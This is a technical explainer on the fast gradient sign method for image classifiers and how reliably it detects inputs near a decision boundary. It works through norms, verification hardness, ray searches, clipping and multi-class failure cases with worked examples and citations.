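# The fast gradient sign method and how reliably it finds points near a decision boundary

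## Decision boundaries and the nearest adversarial example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a neural network so that the network puts it in a different class. It changes every coordinate of the input by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's loss, and needs only one gradient computation. People mostly use it to find out whether a network is easy to fool. Because it takes so little compute, it can also be used to test whether inputs lie near a decision boundary, the surface where one class gives way to another. If a tiny change flips the class, the original input must have been close to the boundary. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, apply this test to large samples of points to estimate how much surface a network's boundary has. The accuracy of the estimate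 depends on how reliably FGSM finds a boundary when one is nearby.

### Scores, softmax and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers (the pixel values of an image, say), and computes one score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$. These raw scores go by the name of logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Most networks then pass the logits through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

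$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_s e^{f_s(x)}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class stays the same, and two classes tie after softmax exactly when their logits tie.

A stack of layers computes the logits. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. That function is usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning it follows one linear formula in one region of the input space and a different one in the next.

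Training requires a number for how badly the network does on an example with correct label $y$. The standard number is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y(x)$. In the example above the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A training algorithm works out how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attack such as FGSM keeps the weights fixed and works out how the loss depends on the input. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, a vector with one entry per input coordinate, and entry $i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as $x_i$ increases. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, write it out in terms of the logits:

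$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla f_y(x) + \sum_j p_j(x)\, \nabla f_j(x)$$

With only two classes, the label $y$ and another class $l$, the input gradient reduces to $p_l(x)\,(\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_y(x))$. It points in the direction that increases the logit difference $f_l(x) - f_y(x)$ fastest, and it is scaled by $p_l(x)$, the softmax probability of $l$.

### The boundary, and what "near" means

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Burfitt and colleagues define it as the set of inputs that have differently classified inputs arbitrarily close by. The definitions differ only if scores tie over a whole region of the input space, in which case the first includes the entire region and the second only its edge. Under both, the predicted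 class changes at the boundary. The logit margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's, is a convenient way to track an input's approach to the boundary between the two classes, where it falls to zero.

Distance to the boundary depends on how one measures the size of a change $\delta$ to the input. Two measures matter for FGSM. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of $\delta$, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

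The boundary point nearest to an input can differ between the Euclidean norm and the max norm. Suppose the input is at the origin in two dimensions and the boundary is the line $3u_1 + u_2 = 4$. The points within a given Euclidean distance of the origin form a disc. As the disc grows, it first touches the line at $(1.2, 0.4)$, at a distance of about 1.26. The points within a given max-norm distance form a square with its sides parallel to the axes. As the square grows, its top right corner reaches the line first, at $(1, 1)$, at a distance of 1. The max norm counts only the largest change, so once the first coordinate has moved by 1, moving the second by the same amount doesn't increase the distance.

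The choice of norm can reverse which of two inputs is closer to a boundary. Suppose a second input's boundary is a vertical line 1.1 to its right. Its distance to the boundary is 1.1 in both norms, so it is farther from its boundary than the first input is in the max norm, but nearer in the Euclidean norm. A count of points within 1.05 of the boundary would include only the first input in the max norm and neither input in the Euclidean norm.

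An adversarial example for $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ is an input $a$ with $\|a - x\| \le \varepsilon$ that the classifier assigns to a different class from $x$. Burfitt and colleagues use this definition, which compares two predictions and does not use the true class. Croce and Hein instead start from an input with a known true class. The two definitions agree for correctly classified inputs, but a randomly sampled point of the input space usually has no true class, in which case only the first definition applies.

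The nearest-boundary distance of $x$ is the size of the smallest change, in any direction, that alters the predicted class. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) calls it the decision boundary distance. Some authors also require the altered input to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This restriction can increase the distance but not reduce it, because it rules out some changes.

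### Distance to a flat boundary

For a flat boundary, an exact formula describes the changes that move an input onto it. Let the boundary be the hyperplane $w \cdot u = b$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of coefficients and $b$ is a number. The gap between an input $x$ and the hyperplane, measured as $|w \cdot x - b|$, is closed by a change $\delta$ if $w \cdot \delta = b - w \cdot x$.

In the max norm, a budget of $t$ allows each coordinate to move by at most $t$. Moving coordinate $i$ by $t$ contributes at most $t|w_i|$, and it contributes exactly that if the move has the right sign. The whole budget can therefore close a gap of at most $t \sum_i |w_i|$, which gives

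$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x - b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

In the Euclidean norm the most efficient move is straight along $w$, at right angles to the hyperplane, and the sum in the denominator becomes the length of $w$:

$$d_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x - b|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

Take $w = (3, -1, 2)$ and $w \cdot x - b = 1.2$. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 6, so the max-norm distance to the boundary is $1.2/6 = 0.2$. The change that achieves it is $(-0.2, +0.2, -0.2)$. Every coordinate moves by the same amount, and the coefficients determine only the signs. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$, so the Euclidean distance is about 0.32. The change that achieves it is about $(-0.26, +0.09, -0.17)$, which is proportional to the coefficients.

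The gap between the two distances is small with three coordinates but can be large with many. If all $n$ coefficients have the same size, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{n}$ times the max-norm distance, a factor of 28 for the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the logits when every pixel changes.

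The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor way to look for the boundary. If each of the 784 coordinates moves by $t$ with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and $w \cdot x$ typically changes by about $1/28$ of what the right signs would give. Real networks tolerate random noise well, yet have adversarial examples close to most images. Mickisch and colleagues infer from this that the boundary is near in a few directions and much farther away in the rest. A search therefore needs a way to pick the direction, and the gradient is the obvious candidate.

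For a network, the gap in the formulas becomes the logit margin between the predicted class $c$ and a rival $l$, and $w$ becomes the difference of their gradients, $\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_l(x)$. For a ReLU network, this is exact in the region around $x$ where a single linear formula holds. If the hyperplane lies outside that region, the true boundary may be somewhere else.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

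Each ReLU in a network is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a single linear function, and finding the nearest boundary point in the max norm is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that a solver that handles each combination of states separately may face $2^n$ cases for a network with $n$ ReLUs. The networks they studied had 300 ReLUs, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Their own solver did much better in practice because it could ignore or discard many of the units during the search.

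Almost certainly, no method can avoid the search in general. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved the same for the problem considered here, which is to decide whether any input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x$ in the max norm is classified differently from $x$ by a ReLU classifier.

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly and a fast method for solving the problem would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class NP. Here, checking a proposed adversarial example means running the network on it and measuring its distance from $x$. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

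Marro and Lombardi prove the hard claim by encoding a logic problem called 3SAT as a classifier. In 3SAT, you are given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all of them.

1. Give the classifier one input coordinate per variable, and read a coordinate above ½ as "true" and anything else as "false".
2. Let $x$ be the point with every coordinate equal to ½, and set $\varepsilon = ½$. The inputs within reach then include every possible assignment of true and false.
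3. Build a network out of ReLUs that outputs class 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and class 0 if it does not, with an exception that keeps $x$ itself in class 0.

An adversarial example for $x$ exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The third step works because ReLUs can imitate logic gates. The function $(\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - \mu))/\mu$ is 0 for $z \le 0$ and 1 for $z \ge \mu$, so it acts as a switch as long as $z$ never falls between 0 and $\mu$. Marro and Lombardi ensure this by assuming that inputs have fixed precision, as digital images do. For real-valued inputs, the quick check can take a list of which units are active and then solve a linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) derives this argument from a 1985 theorem in logic.

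This hardness result is worst-case, and its proof uses contrived networks that encode 3SAT problems. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tested whether the hardness depends on precisely chosen weights by adding random noise to every weight of a worst-case network. He proved that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact method runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. He states explicitly that this does not show typical trained networks are hard to verify, and how hard they are seems to be an empirical question.

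Settling for an approximate answer with a guarantee may not help either. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true distance for a network of $n$ neurons. They proved this only for the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the absolute changes to all coordinates, so the result does not settle the question for the max norm.

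Early solvers were also discouraging. Weng and colleagues mention a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Solvers have improved since then, but there is still a choice between the complete and incomplete verifiers that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. A complete verifier always reaches an answer but may take exponential time. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation and runs in polynomial time, but sometimes cannot decide. Neither is attractive for testing a very large sample of points.

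### What one can ask of an attack

Heuristic attacks search for an adversarial example without any guarantee of finding the nearest one, or of finding one at all. Mickisch and colleagues used one to track the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. They called the exact distance intractable, so they approximated it by the length of the change found by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation of the network.

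*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack tries to cause the largest possible error within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes any error. Fixed-budget attacks suit security testing, where the question is whether an attacker with a given budget can fool the model, and it does not matter if the adversarial example ends up far past the decision boundary. Minimum-norm attacks are for studying the model's geometry, because they estimate how near the boundary is.

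FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, but people also use it to measure how near the decision boundary is. This is legitimate in principle because, except possibly for inputs at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$, an adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$ if and only if the boundary is within $\varepsilon$. But errors matter differently in measurement. Marro and Lombardi observe that an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be nearly as useful as an exact one, because one could correct for the error. An attack that is accurate for most points but misses the boundary completely for others is harder to correct, because a miss looks the same as a point that really is far from the boundary.

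## The fast gradient sign step and what its result proves

Heuristic attacks differ mainly in how they choose a direction. FGSM applies the max-norm rule for a flat boundary to a network, using the input gradient in place of the hyperplane's coefficients.

### From the gradient to the step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Researchers already had a reliable way to find adversarial examples, but it solved a constrained optimisation problem for every image, which made it too slow to run repeatedly during training. FGSM replaces the optimisation with a formula.

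Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, where $L$ is the loss for the class that the network currently predicts. For a small change $\delta$ the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

FGSM treats this approximation as exact and picks the change that raises the loss most within a max-norm budget, $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. The allowed changes form a box, so one can maximise the sum one term at a time, as with the flat boundary. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is negative. If $g_i$ is zero, the coordinate makes no difference and stays where it is. Putting the coordinates back together gives

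$$a = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

Suppose the gradient is $(0.6, -0.02, 0.3)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The step is $(+0.1, -0.1, +0.1)$, and the loss should rise by about $0.1 \times 0.92 = 0.092$. The second coordinate hardly affects the loss, yet it moves as far as the first. The best change under a Euclidean budget would be proportional to the gradient.

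Software libraries also offer this Euclidean version, but the naming is inconsistent. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, call both versions FGSM, while noting that the "sign" belongs only to the max-norm one. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives the formula without the sign function, as do Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Brendel and his co-authors ran code from a third library, which Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, describe as having separate attacks with and without the sign. The difference matters when comparing step sizes, because without the sign $\varepsilon$ is no longer the amount by which each coordinate moves.

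The method also has a targeted version, which computes the loss for a chosen class $t$ and moves against the gradient to lower it. With two classes, raising the loss for one and lowering it for the other give the same step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents FGSM in this targeted form and warns that the attack "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

### Why many tiny changes add up

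Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ coefficients whose average magnitude is $m$. The sign step changes the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and since the magnitudes sum to $mn$, the change is

$$\varepsilon m n$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the number of coordinates, but the change in the score grows in proportion to that number. With $m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score of a 784-pixel MNIST image changes by about 0.4. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, 192 times as many, so the same $m$ and $\varepsilon$ change its score by about 75.

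That comparison holds $m$ fixed, but under common ways of initialising a network, the typical weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The effect then grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the conclusion still holds, but the larger image gains a factor of about 14 rather than 192.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the argument to dispute earlier explanations, which attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. A linear model also has adversarial examples if its input has enough coordinates. An 8-bit image stores each pixel in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that. But a step of 0.007 changed the class that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. That step matched the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding after the network's own conversion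 of the image.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also claims that neural networks behave much like linear models. Networks of ReLUs are piecewise linear by design, because linear units are easier to train, and people tune networks with smoother units so that the units stay mostly in their nearly linear range. If the claim is right, it also explains why FGSM should work, because the approximation behind the step is accurate only to the extent that the network is linear between $x$ and $a$.

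### A classifier for which the step is exact

For two-class logistic regression, FGSM involves no approximation and finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within $\varepsilon$. The model computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z = y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the model predicts $y$. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. The proof has four steps.

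1. The input gradient of the loss is $-y\,\sigma(-z)\,w$. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is always positive, so the signs of the gradient are the signs of $-yw$, and the FGSM change is $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$.
2. This change lowers $z$ by exactly $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.
3. No other change in the box lowers $z$ further, because coordinate $i$ can contribute at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$.
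4. The loss falls as $z$ rises. So the change that gives the lowest $z$ also gives the highest loss, and FGSM has maximised the true loss over the whole box.

Now start from an input that the model assigns to $y$. The prediction flips when $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ exceeds $z$, in other words when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The right-hand side is the max-norm distance from $x$ to the hyperplane, so FGSM succeeds if the boundary is nearer than $\varepsilon$ and fails if it is farther away. An attack's detection rate is the share of points within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary for which it finds an adversarial example. Here the rate is 100%, leaving aside points at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$.

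The loss in this proof is curved, but the curvature only multiplies the whole gradient by the positive number $\sigma(-z)$. This doesn't change the gradient's signs, so it doesn't affect the step unless $\sigma(-z)$ is so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

By the same reasoning, FGSM is exact for a two-class network that follows a single linear formula throughout the box around $x$. The network's input gradient is a positive number times $\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_y(x)$, so its signs give the step that reduces the logit margin fastest. The guarantee no longer holds if there is a third class or if the formula changes inside the box. Burfitt and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting FGSM to provide a more reliable bound for ReLU networks than for others.

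### The success rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the logistic regression case on MNIST images of 3s and 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images after an FGSM step of 0.25. Because the step is exact for this model, the 1% it still classified correctly were more than 0.25 away from the boundary.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" then reports tests on classifiers for which nobody had such a proof. Two were maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Another was a shallow RBF network, which is confident only near fixed centres in the input space and so is far from linear. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

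| Classifier | Test set | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures were very strong evidence that one easily computed linear step can fool a deep network, but they are much less useful for judging how far an image is from the decision boundary. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 shifts every affected pixel by a quarter of its range, or about 64 grey levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this step size on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. That is a fair reason to expect the network to classify the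 digits correctly, but it doesn't show how close the boundary is. An image that is misclassified after a step of 0.25 may have a boundary at 0.24 or at 0.001, and the error rate would be the same. The CIFAR-10 figure is even harder to interpret as a distance, because the step of 0.1 applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Burfitt and colleagues measure boundary volume using steps between 0.0003 and 0.003, which are all smaller than one grey level and roughly 80 to 800 times smaller than 0.25.

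The 2014 results imply a high detection rate at a step of 0.25. FGSM flipped at least 88% of the MNIST test images for the maxout network, even after subtracting the roughly 1% that such a network gets wrong without an attack. The detection rate counts only images within 0.25 of the boundary, and these cannot outnumber the whole test set, so it must also have been at least 88%. The same reasoning does not give a useful bound at a step of 0.001, because most images are farther than that from any boundary and even a perfect attack would have a low success rate.

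In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) show how quickly the success rate falls as the step shrinks. On their MNIST network, a step of 0.2 had success rates ranging from 77% for images of the digit 2 to 99.5% for images of the digit 1. With a step of 0.05, the rate was below 35% for every digit. Some of the drop must come from images whose boundary lies between 0.05 and 0.2 away, but some may come from boundaries within 0.05 that FGSM missed, and success rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

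### One fixed step, or a search along the ray

People run FGSM in two ways, and the results mean different things. The first is to fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, take one step of that size and see whether the class has changed. The second is to keep the same direction, $s = \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, and look along the ray from $x$ for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that changes the class.

The search on the ray is an attempt to find the first-crossing distance,

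$$t^*(x) = \inf\{t > 0 : x + ts \text{ is in a different class from } x\}$$

where inf picks out the point at which the class first changes. Every nonzero entry of $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the point $x + ts$ is at a max-norm distance of exactly $t$ from $x$. The nearest-boundary distance considers all directions, and this one considers only $s$, so $t^*(x)$ can never be the smaller of the two.

In Nicolae and colleagues' library, the search tries $\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$, $2\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$, $3\varepsilon_{\text{step}}$ and so on, and stops at the first success or when the step size passes a maximum $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$. By default, Foolbox searches over 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1, according to its *Gradient-based attacks* documentation.

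Both uses need only one gradient because the direction never changes. They differ in how many times the network must process an input (the number of forward passes).

- A fixed step takes one forward pass and one backward pass to get the prediction and the gradient at $x$, and one more forward pass to classify $a$.
- A search takes the same two passes at $x$, and then one forward pass for each step size it tries. With Foolbox's default that can mean 1,000.

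Burfitt and colleagues use samples of 100,000 points, for which the fixed step requires 100,000 gradients and 100,000 further forward passes. A search over 1,000 step sizes could require 100 million forward passes, most of them on points that never flip, because the search stops early only when it succeeds. Foolbox's default spacing of about 0.001 would also be too coarse, because some of Burfitt and colleagues' step sizes are smaller than that.

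If the class at the far end of an interval starting at $x$ differs from the class at $x$, bisection can locate a boundary crossing between them. Each round tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose endpoints have different classes, so ten rounds narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the interval. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, the crossing found may not be the first.

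The fixed step and the search can also give different results when the path crosses the boundary more than once. For example, a network with a single input $u$ and two ReLUs can have a logit margin of $|u - 0.12| - 0.03$. At $u = 0$ the margin is 0.09 and the loss gradient points to the right. The margin reaches zero at $u = 0.09$, stays negative until $u = 0.15$, and then becomes positive again.

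- A fixed step of 0.1 lands where the margin is $-0.01$, and succeeds.
- A fixed step of 0.2 lands where the margin is 0.05, and fails. It has jumped over the other class.
- A search in steps of 0.05 succeeds on its second try and returns 0.1, slightly more than the true crossing at 0.09.
- A search in steps of 0.08 tries 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and so on, and never succeeds, because the whole band lies between its first two tries.

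So a fixed step can flip a point at one $\varepsilon$ and fail to flip it at a larger one. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the share of points that FGSM flips can fall, even though the share that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary cannot.

How often the ray leaves the original class and then returns to it in real networks is an empirical question. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of a maxout network along the ray from one image of a 4. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, and once the class had changed, it stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. They concluded that adversarial examples fill long stretches of the ray rather than small pockets. Wei and colleagues followed the ray from an image of a 1, which the network still classified as a 1 at a step of 0.05, but as a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. An attacker who wanted a 7 and took the largest of these steps would have overshot.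 The overshoot is harmless to someone who wants any change of class, unless the ray returns to the original class, which it did not do at the step sizes they tried. However, these results cover only two images, and the steps are far larger than those used to measure boundary volume, which have less room to cross a boundary twice.

The distance at which a ray first crosses the boundary depends on the ray's direction, even if the search along it is perfect. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) uses this dependence to compare attacks that take gradients from a substitute network to fool a victim network. For each attack, it measures the max-norm distance to the victim's boundary along the sign direction the attack produces. Its proposed attack gives shorter distances than its competitors. An image's distance to the nearest boundary point is the same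 whichever attack is tested, so the longer first-crossing distances must overstate it.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Suppose that FGSM has produced an input $a$ from $x$, and that three things are true.

1. The network puts $x$ in class $c$.
2. The network puts $a$ in some other class.
3. No coordinate of $a$ differs from the same coordinate of $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

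The straight line from $x$ to $a$ starts in class $c$ and ends outside it, so there is a first point where the class stops being $c$. Inputs in class $c$ and inputs in other classes both lie arbitrarily close to this point, so it is on the decision boundary by Burfitt and colleagues' definition. It is also on the boundary defined by tied scores, because the logits vary continuously along the line and another class's logit cannot overtake that of $c$ without first equalling it. The point lies between $x$ and $a$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in the max norm. The nearest-boundary distance of $x$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

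This argument doesn't use the gradient, so it would work just as well if $a$ had been guessed at random. A poor gradient makes successes rarer but doesn't invalidate them, and the conclusion doesn't depend on how linear or smooth the network is.

A failure is another matter. To go from "the class did not change" to "the boundary is farther away than $\varepsilon$", one needs an extra premise: whenever the boundary is within $\varepsilon$, the step ends in another class. Logistic regression satisfies it. A network in general does not, and there are two ways for it to break down. The boundary may be close in some direction other than $s$, which can happen when there are several classes or when the boundary bends. Or the step may have crossed the boundary and come back, as in the example with the margin. (If the gradient is zero, the step goes nowhere, and the failure contains no information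 at all.)

The 2014 results include a small example of FGSM missing nearby misclassified inputs, although Goodfellow and colleagues did not present it that way. They trained a maxout network on FGSM examples to make it more resistant, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was higher, at 19.6%, on adversarial examples made from the gradients of the original, undefended network. If both tests used the same images and step size, then at least 1.7% of the images had a misclassified input within that step size that the network's own FGSM step missed. The share could be larger, because some images that were misclassified using the network's own gradients may have been classified correctly using the original network's. The fall to 17.9% overstates how far the boundary had moved.

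FGSM gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, never a lower one. A successful fixed step shows that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and a successful search shows that it is at most the step size at which the class changed. Rauber and colleagues warn that when a heuristic attack fails, it is easy to believe mistakenly that a model is robust. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. This is sound because every success gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest is the tightest. However, no number of failed attacks proves a lower bound, which requires a verifier.

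FGSM gives an upper bound on a point's distance from the boundary, but a lower bound on the number of points near it. Every point that FGSM flips is near the boundary, but some points it fails to flip may also be near. Burfitt and colleagues therefore describe their volume as, in principle, a lower bound.

### The starting label and clipping

The proof needs the network's own prediction as the starting class. Many FGSM scripts instead use the dataset's true label, as in training. This causes two problems for misclassified inputs.

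Suppose a two-class linear model has coefficients whose magnitudes sum to 6, and it wrongly assigns $x$ to class $l$ when the true class is $y$. Let the gap $|w \cdot x - b|$ be 0.06, so that the boundary is 0.01 away. FGSM with the true label raises the loss for $y$, which pushes the input deeper into $l$, and a step of 0.02 widens the gap to 0.18. The prediction has not changed, so comparing predictions before and after the step would record a miss, even though the boundary is only half the step size away. A script that only checks whether the output differs from $y$ would record a success, but the output already differed from $y$ before the step, so the script would record a success however far away the boundary was.

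The attack in Nicolae and colleagues' library uses the predicted class as the label unless the user supplies labels. They advise against supplying true labels because of label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the label used to compute it. This problem usually doesn't arise with randomly sampled points, because they have no true label to supply.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a step can push some of them outside that range. Many implementations then clip the result, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping is optional in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* but part of the attack's definition in Nicolae and colleagues' toolbox, so whether a result was clipped is also worth checking.

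If $x$ is a valid image, a success after clipping still proves that there is a boundary within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, because clipping only shortens the change to some coordinates. Clipping also makes the conclusion stronger, because every point on the line from $x$ to $a$ is then a valid image, including the one on the boundary. Without clipping, a success proves that there is a boundary within $\varepsilon$, but possibly only among inputs that are not valid images. A report of the results should state whether the bound is on the distance to the boundary among valid images or among all inputs.

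Clipping can make the attack fail where the unclipped step would succeed. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a pixel at 0 that should go down cannot move. For two-class logistic regression, the clipped step is still the best one available among valid images within $\varepsilon$, because each coordinate moves as far as it can in the useful direction. A failure therefore still means that no valid adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$. In a ray search, clipping bends the path because coordinates stop at different times as they reach the edge of the range. The search still gives an upper bound, but it no longer measures distance along one fixed direction.

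Clipping is dangerous when the starting point is already outside the valid range. In one measurement, Burfitt and colleagues sample points within 0.2 of the training images in every coordinate. Their definition does not confine the samples to valid pixel values, so half of the values sampled around a black MNIST pixel are negative. Their formula for FGSM does not clip, so the measurement is sound as they define it. But if someone repeated it with a library that clips, a coordinate at $-0.15$ would jump to 0, a change 50 times as large as the intended step of 0.003. The third premise would then be false, and a change of class would no longer show that the boundary was within $\varepsilon$.

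## Errors of direction and length: several classes, curvature and kinks

FGSM is exact for a two-class model with a single linear formula throughout the box around $x$. Most classifiers have more than two classes, and a network's formula changes from place to place. Either difference can make FGSM miss a boundary within $\varepsilon$, even when the gradient is computed exactly.

### One gradient for several rivals

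The softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the input gradient for the predicted class $c$ can also take the form

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq c} p_j(x)\,(\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_c(x))$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to one rival class. The difference of gradients is the direction in which that rival's score rises fastest relative to the score of $c$, and the rival's probability is its weight. If there is only one rival, its weight doesn't affect the signs. If there are several, the gradient combines their directions using weights that depend on how high each rival scores at $x$, not on how near its boundary is.

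A linear classifier with two inputs and three classes is enough to make FGSM fail. Let the logits be

$$f_0 = 0, \qquad f_1 = -1 + u_1 + u_2, \qquad f_2 = -2 - 2.5\,(u_1 + u_2)$$

and start at the origin. The logits there are 0, −1 and −2, so the classifier predicts class 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Class 1 pulls each entry of the gradient up by $0.245 \times 1$ and class 2 pulls it down by $0.090 \times 2.5$. The result is about $+0.02$ in both coordinates, and FGSM steps towards class 1.

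The formula for a flat boundary gives a max-norm distance of $1/2 = 0.5$ to class 1, but class 2 is nearer, at $2/5 = 0.4$ in the opposite direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.45$, FGSM moves to $(0.45, 0.45)$, where the logits are 0, −0.1 and −4.25 and the class is still 0. At the opposite corner, $(-0.45, -0.45)$, the logits are 0, −1.9 and 0.25, and the class is 2. A fixed step of 0.45 therefore misses an adversarial example of the same size, and a search along the FGSM ray gives a distance of 0.5, which is 25% too large. Among linear models, FGSM is guaranteed to be exact only for those with two classes.

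All the boundaries in this example are flat, but the loss is curved. It is 0.41 at the start, 0.65 at the corner FGSM reached and 0.89 at the opposite corner. The gradient at the start does not indicate that the loss is higher at the opposite corner. An attack that took many small gradient steps from the origin would fail in the same way, because the loss rises all the way to $(0.45, 0.45)$.

Finding the true maximum of the loss would have worked here, but it can fail when there are three classes. If the correct class is listed first, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a loss of 1.08 and leave the prediction correct, while 0.49, 0.51 and 0 give a loss of only 0.71 but change the prediction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore raise the probabilities of two wrong classes together when it should have raised one of them further. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as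 a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives an example with a linear three-class classifier. The input that maximises the cross-entropy within a distance of 0.8 is still classified correctly, although a search that treats each wrong class separately finds an adversarial example at that distance.

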